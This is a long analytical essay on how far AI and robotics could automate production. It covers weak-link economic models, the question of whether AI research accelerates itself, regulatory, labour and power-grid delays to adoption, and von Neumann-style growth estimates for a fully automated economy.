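| Close to 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.7 | About 1,100 | About 22,000 |

Partial automation can therefore make an industry much more productive, but every figure in the table is a ceiling that better machines cannot raise. With σ at 0.5 and workers in their old tasks, the ceiling is 20 times today's output, which assumes machines do an unlimited amount of each automated task. If they did 100 times as much of each as is done today, output would already be 16.8 times today's. Automating more tasks helps much more than improving the machines further. At 99% automation, the ceiling in this case rises from 20 to 100, and at 100% there is no ceiling.

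Binder, who expects full automation to transform industry, writes that if people keep one task in twenty, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, and that by then engineers will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks. His figure, the most cautious in the right-hand column, assumes that workers can move to the remaining tasks. But a truck driver cannot quickly become a chip-plant technician, and where the remaining work is an occasional repair at thousands of remote sites, many of the workers will be waiting for something to break. On the other hand, a production chain could also recruit people from the rest of the economy.

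Partial automation may also help less than the formula implies because doing one task makes people better at related ones, as the economist Philip Trammell suggests in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026). For example, a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it might hand the writing to AI. If the programmer then debugs the unfamiliar code at half the speed, debugging fills the whole day and AI has saved no time. Trammell cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin that found much the same. He concludes that automating the second half of a job should matter much more than automating the first.

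### Jones and Tonetti's history and forecast

Aghion and his co-authors described the possible effects of weak links, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure the actual effects. They had ChatGPT list tasks that an industry needed both in 1950 and today, such as planting seed or painting cars, and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. In US private business, the automated share of tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

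Jones and Tonetti combine these shares with official data on output, pay and capital to estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They calculate that the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on tasks beyond those they did in 1950. This fits the example above, in which better machines soon add little unless they also spread to new tasks.

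The historical results are only as reliable as ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation happened. If the true speed was half the estimate, machines' measured lead over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much total output would rise if certain kinds of work were unlimited, using σ = 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and unlimited software would raise total output by less than 1%. If desk work accounts for a third of the economy and AI could do an unlimited amount of it, total output would rise by a little under 20%.

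That second figure assumes that the replaced office workers produce nothing else. If they all moved into the remaining human work and were as productive as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%, even with no extra machines. The gain is also very sensitive to σ. If the office workers stay idle, output rises by 50% when σ is 0.5 and more than triples when σ is 0.75.

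Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole economy since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. The model no longer describes a real economy at that point, but growth would already be far beyond any precedent.

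Whether the last tasks can ever be automated makes little difference to growth for a long time. In the slower scenario, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that eventually automates everything with one where people keep 3% of tasks forever. The two grow at almost the same rate for 75 years. After that, growth explodes in the first economy and falls towards 0.5% a year in the second, which is the assumed rate at which people improve.

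These forecasts are still changing. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the same work, in which AI raises output by only 4% by 2040 and any runaway growth becomes visible only in the next century. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives a 2040 growth rate of 13% in the fastest scenario, compared with 9.6% in the March 2026 version, which is marked preliminary.

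### Weak links in research

Research also consists of tasks, so the same formula applies if Y stands for the flow of new ideas. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If AI could do an unlimited amount of 90% of research tasks and σ were 0.5, ideas would arrive ten times as fast if scientists stayed in their old roles, and 100 times as fast if they all moved to the remaining tasks.

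Moving scientists to the remaining tasks helps only if those tasks need scientists. Research may instead be limited by computing power, data or the months a durability test takes, which would also limit a laboratory with no people. Automating every human task in research would therefore remove the human bottlenecks but could leave others.

A tenfold increase in the flow of ideas also produces less than tenfold growth, because ideas get harder to find. In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. Automated research can speed itself up only if it finds improvements faster than they become harder to find.

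Epoch AI describes the simplest version of this feedback in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, who then find still better algorithms. In the usual model, this progress would keep accelerating if past data show that the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind it. But past effort grew over years, so later researchers could build on earlier results. A million AI researchers who start at the same time cannot build on what the others have not yet found, so extra researchers working in parallel may achieve less than the past data suggest.

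### Growth that runs away despite bottlenecks

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) get a much more dramatic result. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. In their model, research in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help run software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

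Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change this result if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. In the worked example, with σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, the ceiling is 400 times today's output when people do 5% of tasks and 1,600 times when they do 2.5%. If the human share halved every year, the ceiling would quadruple every year, and an economy could grow extremely fast even if people always did some of the tasks.

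Bazzichi and colleagues contrast their work with that of Jones and Tonetti, but the two are closer than their conclusions suggest. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's faster scenario, even with weak links. They disagree mainly about when. Bazzichi and colleagues find that it happens within six years of automating software research, while Jones and Tonetti find that it takes more than thirty years of machines improving as fast as computers have.

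Automating software research may not be enough, since Trammell and Korinek conclude from a literature review that automating research might not transform growth unless machines also take over production. In *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought gives about a 50% chance that feedback from better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for making more chips alone. Making more chips requires factories, mines and power plants, so the 80% applies only once machines can do the work described in the previous two sections.

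### Is AI research already speeding itself up?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers would need to measure to know whether AI progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding people and chips. Full automation does not guarantee that it would, because each improvement could still be harder to make than the last, even if an AI designs its own successor without help.

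Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They measure capability by Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. On their rough figures, doubling research effort eventually doubles the efficiency of algorithms, which raises the index by about 4.5 points. If each point makes research about 15% more productive, a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research effort again, and the process sustains itself. If each point adds less, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before, and the effect fades.

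To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed the earlier model gave Anthropic's engineers no help. In a more recent survey, the engineers said AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, an initial doubling of research effort leads to further rises of 47%, then 24%, and so on. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive over the same period.

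The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, because it comes from employees' own impressions and covers only part of research. If the true gain was twofold, the estimate would be about 4% per point. But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and they also cite a figure of ten times. Using ten times and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. The calculation therefore gives little confidence that the process is still fading, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

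METR later found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. This doesn't settle the question, because AI could double a company's pace once without speeding it up further.

Even a real acceleration might be short. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will help more with some parts of research than with others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training then needs 50.5% of the original computing power, so overall efficiency has slightly less than doubled, and further work on the same process can save almost no more computing power. Some processes also have a natural limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

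They also distinguish AI that is good at improving algorithms from AI that is useful in the wider economy. Work on algorithms can be scored quickly and reliably, unlike much engineering and nearly all maintenance. AI's progress in optimising software and proving theorems could therefore accelerate while factory automation continued at its old pace. But AI might also discover how to learn from very few examples, and its progress would then quickly spread to other kinds of work.

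### How well can plentiful tasks replace scarce ones?

Nobody has measured σ between tasks directly. Jones and Tonetti rely instead on studies of substitution between capital and labour. One literature review finds an average elasticity of about 0.3, one recent study finds 0.4 to 0.5, and another finds 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for σ, because when firms switch tasks from workers to machines, capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

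They also point to the share of national income that goes to owners of computers and other information technology. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought enough of it to raise its share of income. The share did rise from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0%.

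This is good evidence that σ was below 1 for past computers, which could do only certain tasks, but it is less clear that σ will be as low as 0.3 for AI. Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario is also close to explosive growth. Their measure of the feedback's strength must exceed 1 for growth to explode, and it is about 0.95 in that scenario. In their approximate formula, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, which is well within the range of published estimates, increases the measure to about 1.3, though a full recalculation might change this result.

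There is even less evidence for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest testing this by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, by asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

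### How fast will the remaining tasks disappear?

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business, and 4.2% in the computer industry. If people still did 19% of tasks in 2023, they would do about 8% in 2076 at the first rate and about 2% at the second. Anthropic similarly estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that was previously beyond them. This agreement only mildly supports the estimates, because both depend on a language model's ratings.

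With σ at 0.3 and workers free to move, the ceiling on output doubles about every 29 years if machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. At 4.2%, the rate in the computer industry, it doubles about every 12 years. For the ceiling to double every year, machines would have to take over 38% of the remaining tasks each year, roughly nine times the computer industry's rate.

Some recent evidence suggests much faster change, at least in desk work. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used by AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But these figures measure success and use on selected tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti count a task as automated when machines do it throughout an industry.

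Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. He could accept their formula and still reach that figure. In an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that the growth rate of the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. That measure includes better algorithms, but it is little help in predicting when machines will take over plumbing or repairs.

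### Can engineers remove a weak link?

A task that machines cannot do may stop holding back automation if engineers find a way to make the product without it. In the 1950s, workers joined electronic components by hand, and the number of joints limited how complex a computer could be. Engineers removed most of those joints by inventing the integrated circuit, in which the components and most of their connections are made as one piece. People still route wire harnesses by hand, but that task might also disappear if designers replaced loose cables with rigid parts that snap together.

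Binder expects a good deal of reorganisation, since factories need nimble fingers partly because engineers designed them for people. A machine does not have to grip a drill by its handle if the drill is mounted on its arm. Empiricrafting's *Weak Links, Strong Predictions*, a discussion among economists of Kremer's model, similarly concludes that substitution and reorganisation matter much more for the whole economy than for a single production process.

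Jones and Tonetti's model allows people to change how they do a task, but not to eliminate it. Farmers can till the soil by hand, with an ox or with a tractor steered by satellite, but they always have to till it. The historical data have the same limit, because ChatGPT was told to list only tasks that existed both in 1950 and today. Tasks that engineers had designed out of production by 2023 are missing, so the data cannot show how often this happens.

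Redesign can also add weak links. Jones and Tonetti note that if every task is essential, a new task can easily reduce output. Integrated circuits eliminated millions of hand-soldered joints, but they have to be made in plants that are full of delicate equipment and still employ thousands of technicians and engineers.

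## What delays automation once machines can do the work?

Technologies that already work and pay for themselves have often taken decades to come into general use. Firms have to reorganise around them, laws may require human involvement, and power lines and factories take years to build. American factories took about 45 years to switch most of their machinery to electric motors. A delay that long would probably rule out full automation by 2076 unless capable machines arrived within the next few years, but a delay of ten years would make little difference.

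### How factories changed to electric motors

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. The whole system had to turn even if only one machine was needed. Long shafts wasted power, so owners built factories several storeys high and packed the machines around the shafts.

Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, and factories began using electric motors about two years later. According to Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899. Their share reached about half around 1919 and 78% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

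The economist Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), attributed much of this delay to the need to reorganise factories. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a few large motors and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but left the factory's layout unchanged. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, spread them over a single floor with cranes overhead, and stop one without stopping the others. But this usually required a new building, and architects and managers had to learn how to design and run one.

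Owners also had a sound financial reason to wait. Suppose an old steam mill costs $10 to run for each roll of cloth, while a new electric mill would cost $7 per roll to run and $4 to pay off. The owner keeps the steam mill, because $10 is less than $11. Someone who needs a new mill anyway builds an electric one, because a new steam mill would cost $13 per roll to run and pay off. Electricity then spreads only as fast as old mills wear out and new ones open. If the electric mill cost $5 per roll to run, the total would be $9, and the owner would save money by scrapping the steam mill at once.

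How fast firms replace working plants with automated ones depends on how much they would save. At TSMC's planned Arizona chip plants, staff would cost so little compared with the equipment that removing every worker would not justify scrapping a plant. Full automation there would have to come through new plants or gradual changes to old ones. An owner whose main cost is labour would have much more reason to replace a plant quickly.

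### Generative AI has spread faster

Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, spread much faster at first than electric motors did. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that about 40% of American adults under 65 were using it in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached about 20% of adults two years after its first mass-market product, and personal computers took three years to reach the same share. Yet most users turned to generative AI only occasionally, and Bick and colleagues estimated that it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours.

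Use has grown a lot since then. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks AI because of the electricity it needs, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that major AI providers had three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. Revenue per user therefore rose by about two thirds, which suggests that people are also using AI more heavily.

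Chatbots could spread quickly because people already had phones and computers to run them on. An office worker who drafts emails with AI is using a new tool without reorganising the work, much like a factory owner who bought one large electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. Fast adoption of this kind is weak evidence that firms will quickly rebuild laboratories, mines and factories to run without people.

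### Laws that require a person

Some laws require a licensed person to do a task even if a machine could do it. American states generally require a licensed engineer to take responsibility for the plans of a bridge or large building, and an AI cannot hold the licence. The engineer still supplies labour when they find mistakes in the plans, but they can satisfy the law with little work by signing whatever the AI produces, although they remain responsible if the structure fails.

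Medicine has similar rules. In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system can act by itself. Renewing a prescription is one of the simpler decisions in medicine, and AI could probably have handled many renewals a few years earlier. Utah had to make an exception to its rules for a single company, Doctronic, which made the system, and the other 49 states have their own rules.

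Other rules delay automation even though they weren't written to protect jobs. In the US, the driver of a truck that breaks down on the road must put out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, which is impossible if the cab is empty. The driverless-truck company Aurora asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Regulators refused in December 2024, and Aurora sued. In October 2025, years after the request, the regulators granted a temporary waiver.

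Product approval rules apply whether a person or a machine invented the product. A drug company that replaced all its chemists with AI would still have to test each drug on patients and wait for a regulator to study the results. Aircraft, medical devices and car parts go through similar checks. Automation can shorten the paperwork but not the trials.

Unsettled liability also delays automation, though less visibly. When a doctor makes a harmful mistake, the patient knows whom to sue, and the doctor has insurance. When an unsupervised AI makes one, the blame could fall on its developer, the hospital or whoever switched off the human review. A cautious hospital will keep a doctor in charge until courts or insurers settle the question. Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that covers its AI, so insurers seem willing to price the risk, at least for simple cases.

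Caution is often reasonable where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI can take decades to spread in such fields. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A rule that slowed the tool's adoption would have helped patients. For a reliable machine, the same rule only causes delay, but regulators often cannot tell whether a machine is reliable until someone has run a long trial.

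### Preferences, unions and voters

People may want a human to do a job even when a machine does it well. Partly for this reason, Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects therapists and judges, among others, to be safe for the immediate future. But this preference protects jobs in services much more than jobs in production. Few people care whether a person assembled the battery they buy, and the market for handmade goods that people pay extra for is tiny compared with factory output.

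Lifts are an intermediate case. By about 1900 engineers had built lifts that passengers could operate with a button, but many American buildings kept human operators for another half century, partly because passengers did not trust a lift without one. The economist James Bessen examined the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the lift operator. Automation changed many of the others greatly but left some of their tasks to people.

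Workers can also delay automation by bargaining. Driverless vehicles have carried containers at the Chinese port of Qingdao since 2017, but on the American East and Gulf coasts, the dockworkers' contract forbids fully automated terminals. Their union struck for three days in October 2024, mainly over pay and automation, and won a contract that keeps the ban until September 2030. The new contract allows partly automated cranes but protects jobs. Dockworkers can get such terms because a port cannot easily move and even a short strike costs its customers a lot of money. Few chip designers or laboratory technicians have such leverage, and a company that opens a new factory may have no union to bargain with.

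Politicians sometimes block automation that is already in use elsewhere. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing commercial robotaxis in the state outside New York City. She withdrew the plan in February because the legislature did not support it, although driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several other American cities. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025. These decisions concern services voters use or jobs they can see. A factory that replaces its night shift with robots is less likely to provoke a law. Tawil also notes that American policy is to speed up AI, partly to stay ahead of China.

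Opposition to AI data centres could matter more for production. The IEA reports that communities are pushing back against data centres, and that concern about electricity prices and the environment is growing. A town can refuse a data centre even if it has no view on automated chipmaking. Developers can usually look for another site, but they lose time, and the best sites are those with spare power.

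### Power, chips and construction

An economy that replaced its workers with AI and robots would need a lot of new equipment, most of which would need electricity. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects that they will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That would be about 3% of the world's electricity. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, adds that 93 large AI sites alone would need about 50 gigawatts, roughly Great Britain's peak demand.

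Delivering the power is a bigger problem than generating it. *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gives typical times from the debate around the outlook: two or three years to build a data centre, about twice as long for a high-voltage line or substation, and 10 to 15 years for a plan to expand a whole grid. Buyers used to wait 6 to 12 months for a large transformer, which changes the voltage of the supply, and now wait two to four years. A company can therefore finish a data centre before the grid can supply it with power.

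Chips are also in short supply. The IEA's June 2026 presentation *Key questions on energy and AI* lists computer memory and advanced packaging among the bottlenecks, along with gas turbines, transformers and grid connections, on a scale of two to six years. Advanced packaging joins processors and memory chips so closely that they work almost as one. The IEA expects the shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

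Developers have tried to avoid the grid by building gas-fired power stations next to their data centres. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because turbines break down and demand fluctuates. Turbines are scarce too, after orders rose by 70% in 2025. Small nuclear reactors will not be available before the next decade, according to O'Sullivan. The IEA also projects that CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026), and the growing use of gas and coal could lead governments to restrict new sites.

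Part of the delay is administrative. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting for a grid connection, including power plants, batteries and large users such as data centres. It estimates that better equipment and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of them to connect in the near term, which suggests that much of the queue could clear before anyone builds new lines. Some of the queued projects would never have gone ahead anyway.

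Robots themselves would add little to the demand for power. If a humanoid used 500 watts on average, 100 million of them would need 50 gigawatts, about as much as the 93 AI sites. The factories, mines and data centres needed to build and run them would use far more. Binder, who modelled what would happen if AGI arrived today, expects electricity generation to grow more slowly than robot production at first because power plants are so expensive. In his model, generation still doubles in about four years and again in another two.

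American electricity generation last took about thirty years to double, from the mid-1970s to 2005. A doubling in four years looks optimistic, since even a new power line takes longer than that. However, demand has grown slowly in recent decades, and nobody has tried to build grids with robots. If the first doubling took twelve years instead of four, automation would come eight years later. Shortages of this kind will probably limit how many robots and AI systems can work in the 2030s, but they are much less likely to affect whether production can run without people in 2076.

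### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best-known argument that slow change outside the laboratory will matter more than progress within it. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think "the speed of human and organizational change" will mainly determine how fast society changes, because people have to redesign jobs, companies and laws before a new ability has much effect.

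Kapoor and colleagues disagree both with AI executives who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and with people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Unlike many sceptics, they ask whether trials could be faster, for instance through testing in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change. They also criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they regard as safer than human drivers.

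The history of electric motors supports the essay's view that reorganisation takes time. But the essay gives no dates, and it treats the obstacles as problems that people should solve, which would speed up automation. Its position is therefore about as consistent with full automation in the 2060s as with full automation never happening.

Some of their caution is about what AI can do. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers written by leading AI agents. Tawil places Kapoor and Narayanan in a "patient" camp that expects it to be more than ten years before AI can do many work tasks reliably. If AI became reliable sooner, organisations would still take time to change, but one important reason for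 their slowness would disappear.

### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

Tawil puts Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, in the same camp. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and total output by about 1%. He got the productivity figure by multiplying three estimates: AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value; about 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years; and AI would cut total costs on those tasks by about 14.4%.

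All three numbers describe the AI of about 2023. The 20% comes from ratings of what GPT-4 and related software could do, the 23% from MIT FutureTech's study of computer vision, and the savings from experiments with early chatbots and writing tools. Binder objects that this kind of calculation essentially holds AI's abilities fixed for ten years. The objection is strong because the three numbers are multiplied together, so errors in them compound. If each doubled, the gain would be eight times as large, or 5.3%.

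The estimate is still a useful record of how little the AI of 2023 would have changed the economy by itself, but it has almost no bearing on 2076. When the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled American economists in May 2026, Acemoglu said there was little evidence outside coding that AI would affect highly skilled workers, though he expected it to displace customer service staff. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that almost two thirds of the panel, weighted by confidence, were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Fewer than 10% thought it would.

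### How much would a delay matter by 2076?

Binder argues that regulation and slow adoption will delay automation, but that competition will keep them from stopping it. If one American state bans the robots, factories will open in another. If the United States refuses them and China does not, China will gain a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would fail unless they stopped every other country from obtaining the technology, because at least one would accept it.

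Competition between firms works in a similar way. An established company may take years to reorganise, but a new one can design its factory around robots from the start, as the builders of new mills did with electric motors. Binder adds that AGI would spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like cars or trains, since it could step into existing jobs. Unlike electric motors, it could also help plan the new factory, but the company would still have to wait for an electrical transformer and a building permit.

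Binder's argument works only if automation offers a large advantage. Nuclear reactors were expensive, so countries that refused them lost little. Some countries restricted nuclear power, and although others, such as France and China, kept building reactors, its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% today. A country that refused an economy able to grow without workers would lose far more, and its rivals could use their extra industry to make weapons. The argument is therefore fairly convincing for full automation, but weaker for the partial automation that would come before it, when the savings are smaller and unions and regulators have more to protect.

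Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", given that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is true of a few years, but electric motors took decades to be widely adopted. The LEAP panel's AGI forecast, which covers only desk work, can illustrate how much the length of the delay matters. If full automation came a fixed number of years after AGI, AGI would have to arrive at least that many years before 2076 to meet the fifty-year deadline.

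| Delay after AGI | Latest year for AGI | Chance of AGI by then, from the LEAP experts' medians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2076 | About 66% |
| 11 years | 2065 | 60% |
| 26 years | 2050 | 40% |
| 37 years | 2039 | 20% |

These figures give only the chance that AGI arrives early enough. Full automation also needs capable robots. An 11-year delay barely changes the chance, but a 37-year delay cuts it by more than two thirds. If the delay were 45 years, as it was for electric motors, AGI would have to arrive by 2031.

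The delay would probably be shorter if AGI came later. Companies are already building power lines, testing robots and arguing with regulators, and an AGI that arrived in 2050 would benefit from 24 years of that work. So if the long delays come mainly from grids and laws, the later rows of the table are somewhat too pessimistic.

The delay also depends on how much production is to be automated. Only one country has to permit the first production chain without workers, and its owners can build new plants for it, so a delay of about ten years after machines are ready seems plausible. Automating most of the world's production would take longer, because some old plants would still make money and some countries would prefer to keep their workers.

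## What would follow if technology were designed and made without human labour?

If machines designed and made technology without human labour, industry could probably grow far faster than it ever has, because the number of workers would no longer limit it. Binder calculates from US data that physical output could double about once a year, instead of once every few decades. Wages rise in some economists' models and fall in others, but in most models workers' share of income shrinks. Governments that needed neither workers nor soldiers might have less reason to listen to their citizens.

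### When factories can make workers

A company that spends its profits on a second factory has to find people to work there. Across a whole economy the workforce grows slowly, so extra factories would soon stand idle. Binder thinks this is why Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out buildings and machines. Unlike human workers, robots can be made in factories. An economy that ran on robots could put this year's output into new machines and the robots to operate them, then reinvest next year's larger output.

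In the 1930s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest rate at which an economy can grow by reinvesting everything it makes. In the simplest case, the economy makes a single good that serves as both material and equipment. Each unit of yearly output uses up 0.5 units of materials and requires 0.6 units of equipment, and 10% of the equipment wears out each year. An economy with 60 units of equipment therefore makes 100 units a year. It uses 50 as materials and 6 to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves 44 for new equipment. The growth rate is 44/60, or in one formula:

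g = (1 − 0.5)/0.6 − 0.1 ≈ 0.73

At 73% a year, with output reinvested as soon as it is ready, the economy doubles in about eleven months. If every machine needed a human operator and nobody was looking for work, the 44 units would be useless as equipment, so people would consume them and the economy would not grow.

Suppose that each unit of output also requires 0.01 units of robots and computer chips, which wear out at the same rate as other equipment. The growth rate would then fall only to 72%, or to 61% if the robots and chips cost ten times as much.

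Real economies make many goods, and QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* sets out the general version. Matrix A lists how much of each good every activity uses, matrix B lists how much it makes, and a row of numbers, x, gives the scale of each activity. Next year's inputs have to come out of this year's output, so if every activity grows by the same factor α each year, xB must be at least αxA for every good. The maximum growth factor is the largest α for which some mix of activities meets this condition.

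The starting mix of machines and materials strongly affects growth. Suppose a tonne of steel takes a year to become one machine, and a machine makes four tonnes of steel in a year and then wears out. An economy with 10 machines and 20 tonnes of steel will have 20 machines and 40 tonnes a year later, so it doubles every year. One with 10 machines and only 5 tonnes will also have 40 tonnes a year later, but just 5 machines. Today's economies are in a similar position, because they make a lot of consumer goods and services and relatively few of the machines that make other machines.

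### Binder's calculation for the United States

Binder applied von Neumann's method to input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelting, for example, buys electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and the US government still compiles them. Binder used the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, along with records of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. He replaced the workers with robots and chips and calculated how fast the whole system could expand.

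In this calculation, physical output doubled roughly every year, and tables for other advanced economies gave similar results. This is many times faster than the 3.5% annual growth that economists forecast up to 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. An economy growing at this rate would mainly produce machinery, materials, energy and factories, so the growth would not depend on automating the work of doctors or babysitters.

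Binder considers the estimate conservative because he assumes no new technology beyond what automation itself requires. Production methods designed for machines instead of human workers would probably allow faster growth. But nobody would reinvest all the output. Binder finds that if people consumed half of it, the economy and the flow of goods to people would both double every 20 months.

Construction takes time, and delays reduce growth more when an economy is growing quickly. In the one-good example, suppose that new equipment comes into use a year after it is made. The economy has grown by then, so the equipment adds proportionally less to it. The growth rate satisfies g = 0.83e^(−g) − 0.1, which gives about 44%, and the economy doubles every 19 months instead of every 11. Binder's economy still doubles in well under two years when construction delays are included.

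Growth would be slower in the first few years, for the same reason as in the example with too little steel. In a simpler model with 71 sectors, Binder finds that overall production takes several years to double, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. He expects electricity generation to double in four years and again in the next two. If all output did the same and then doubled every year, it would be four times today's level after six years and 64 times after ten. Almost all of that growth would come in the last four years, so the economy could look fairly ordinary for several years after machines became able to do everything.

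Automated design could add to this growth. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do any work, given enough computing power. If they only do production work, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. If they also do research, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and computing power grows by 20% a year, output grows by 30% a year. Restrepo concludes that automated research need not cause explosive growth, but he takes the growth of computing power as given. Binder studies how fast an economy could supply such machines, so the two results are compatible.

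### From directed workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages by which an economy might reach this point. In the first, AI directs human workers, much as in the society with earpieces that Lee imagines, improves whole factories, and coordinates large projects. This stage requires no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI can do the planning.

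Forethought estimates that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better advice would make workers twice as productive, better organisation would make firms three times as productive, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output twelvefold, which Forethought rounds down. The first two gains probably overlap, however, because well-run firms tend to attract good workers. Some of the best firms also have better equipment, which advice can't supply. If each of the three gains were only 50%, output would rise 3.4-fold.

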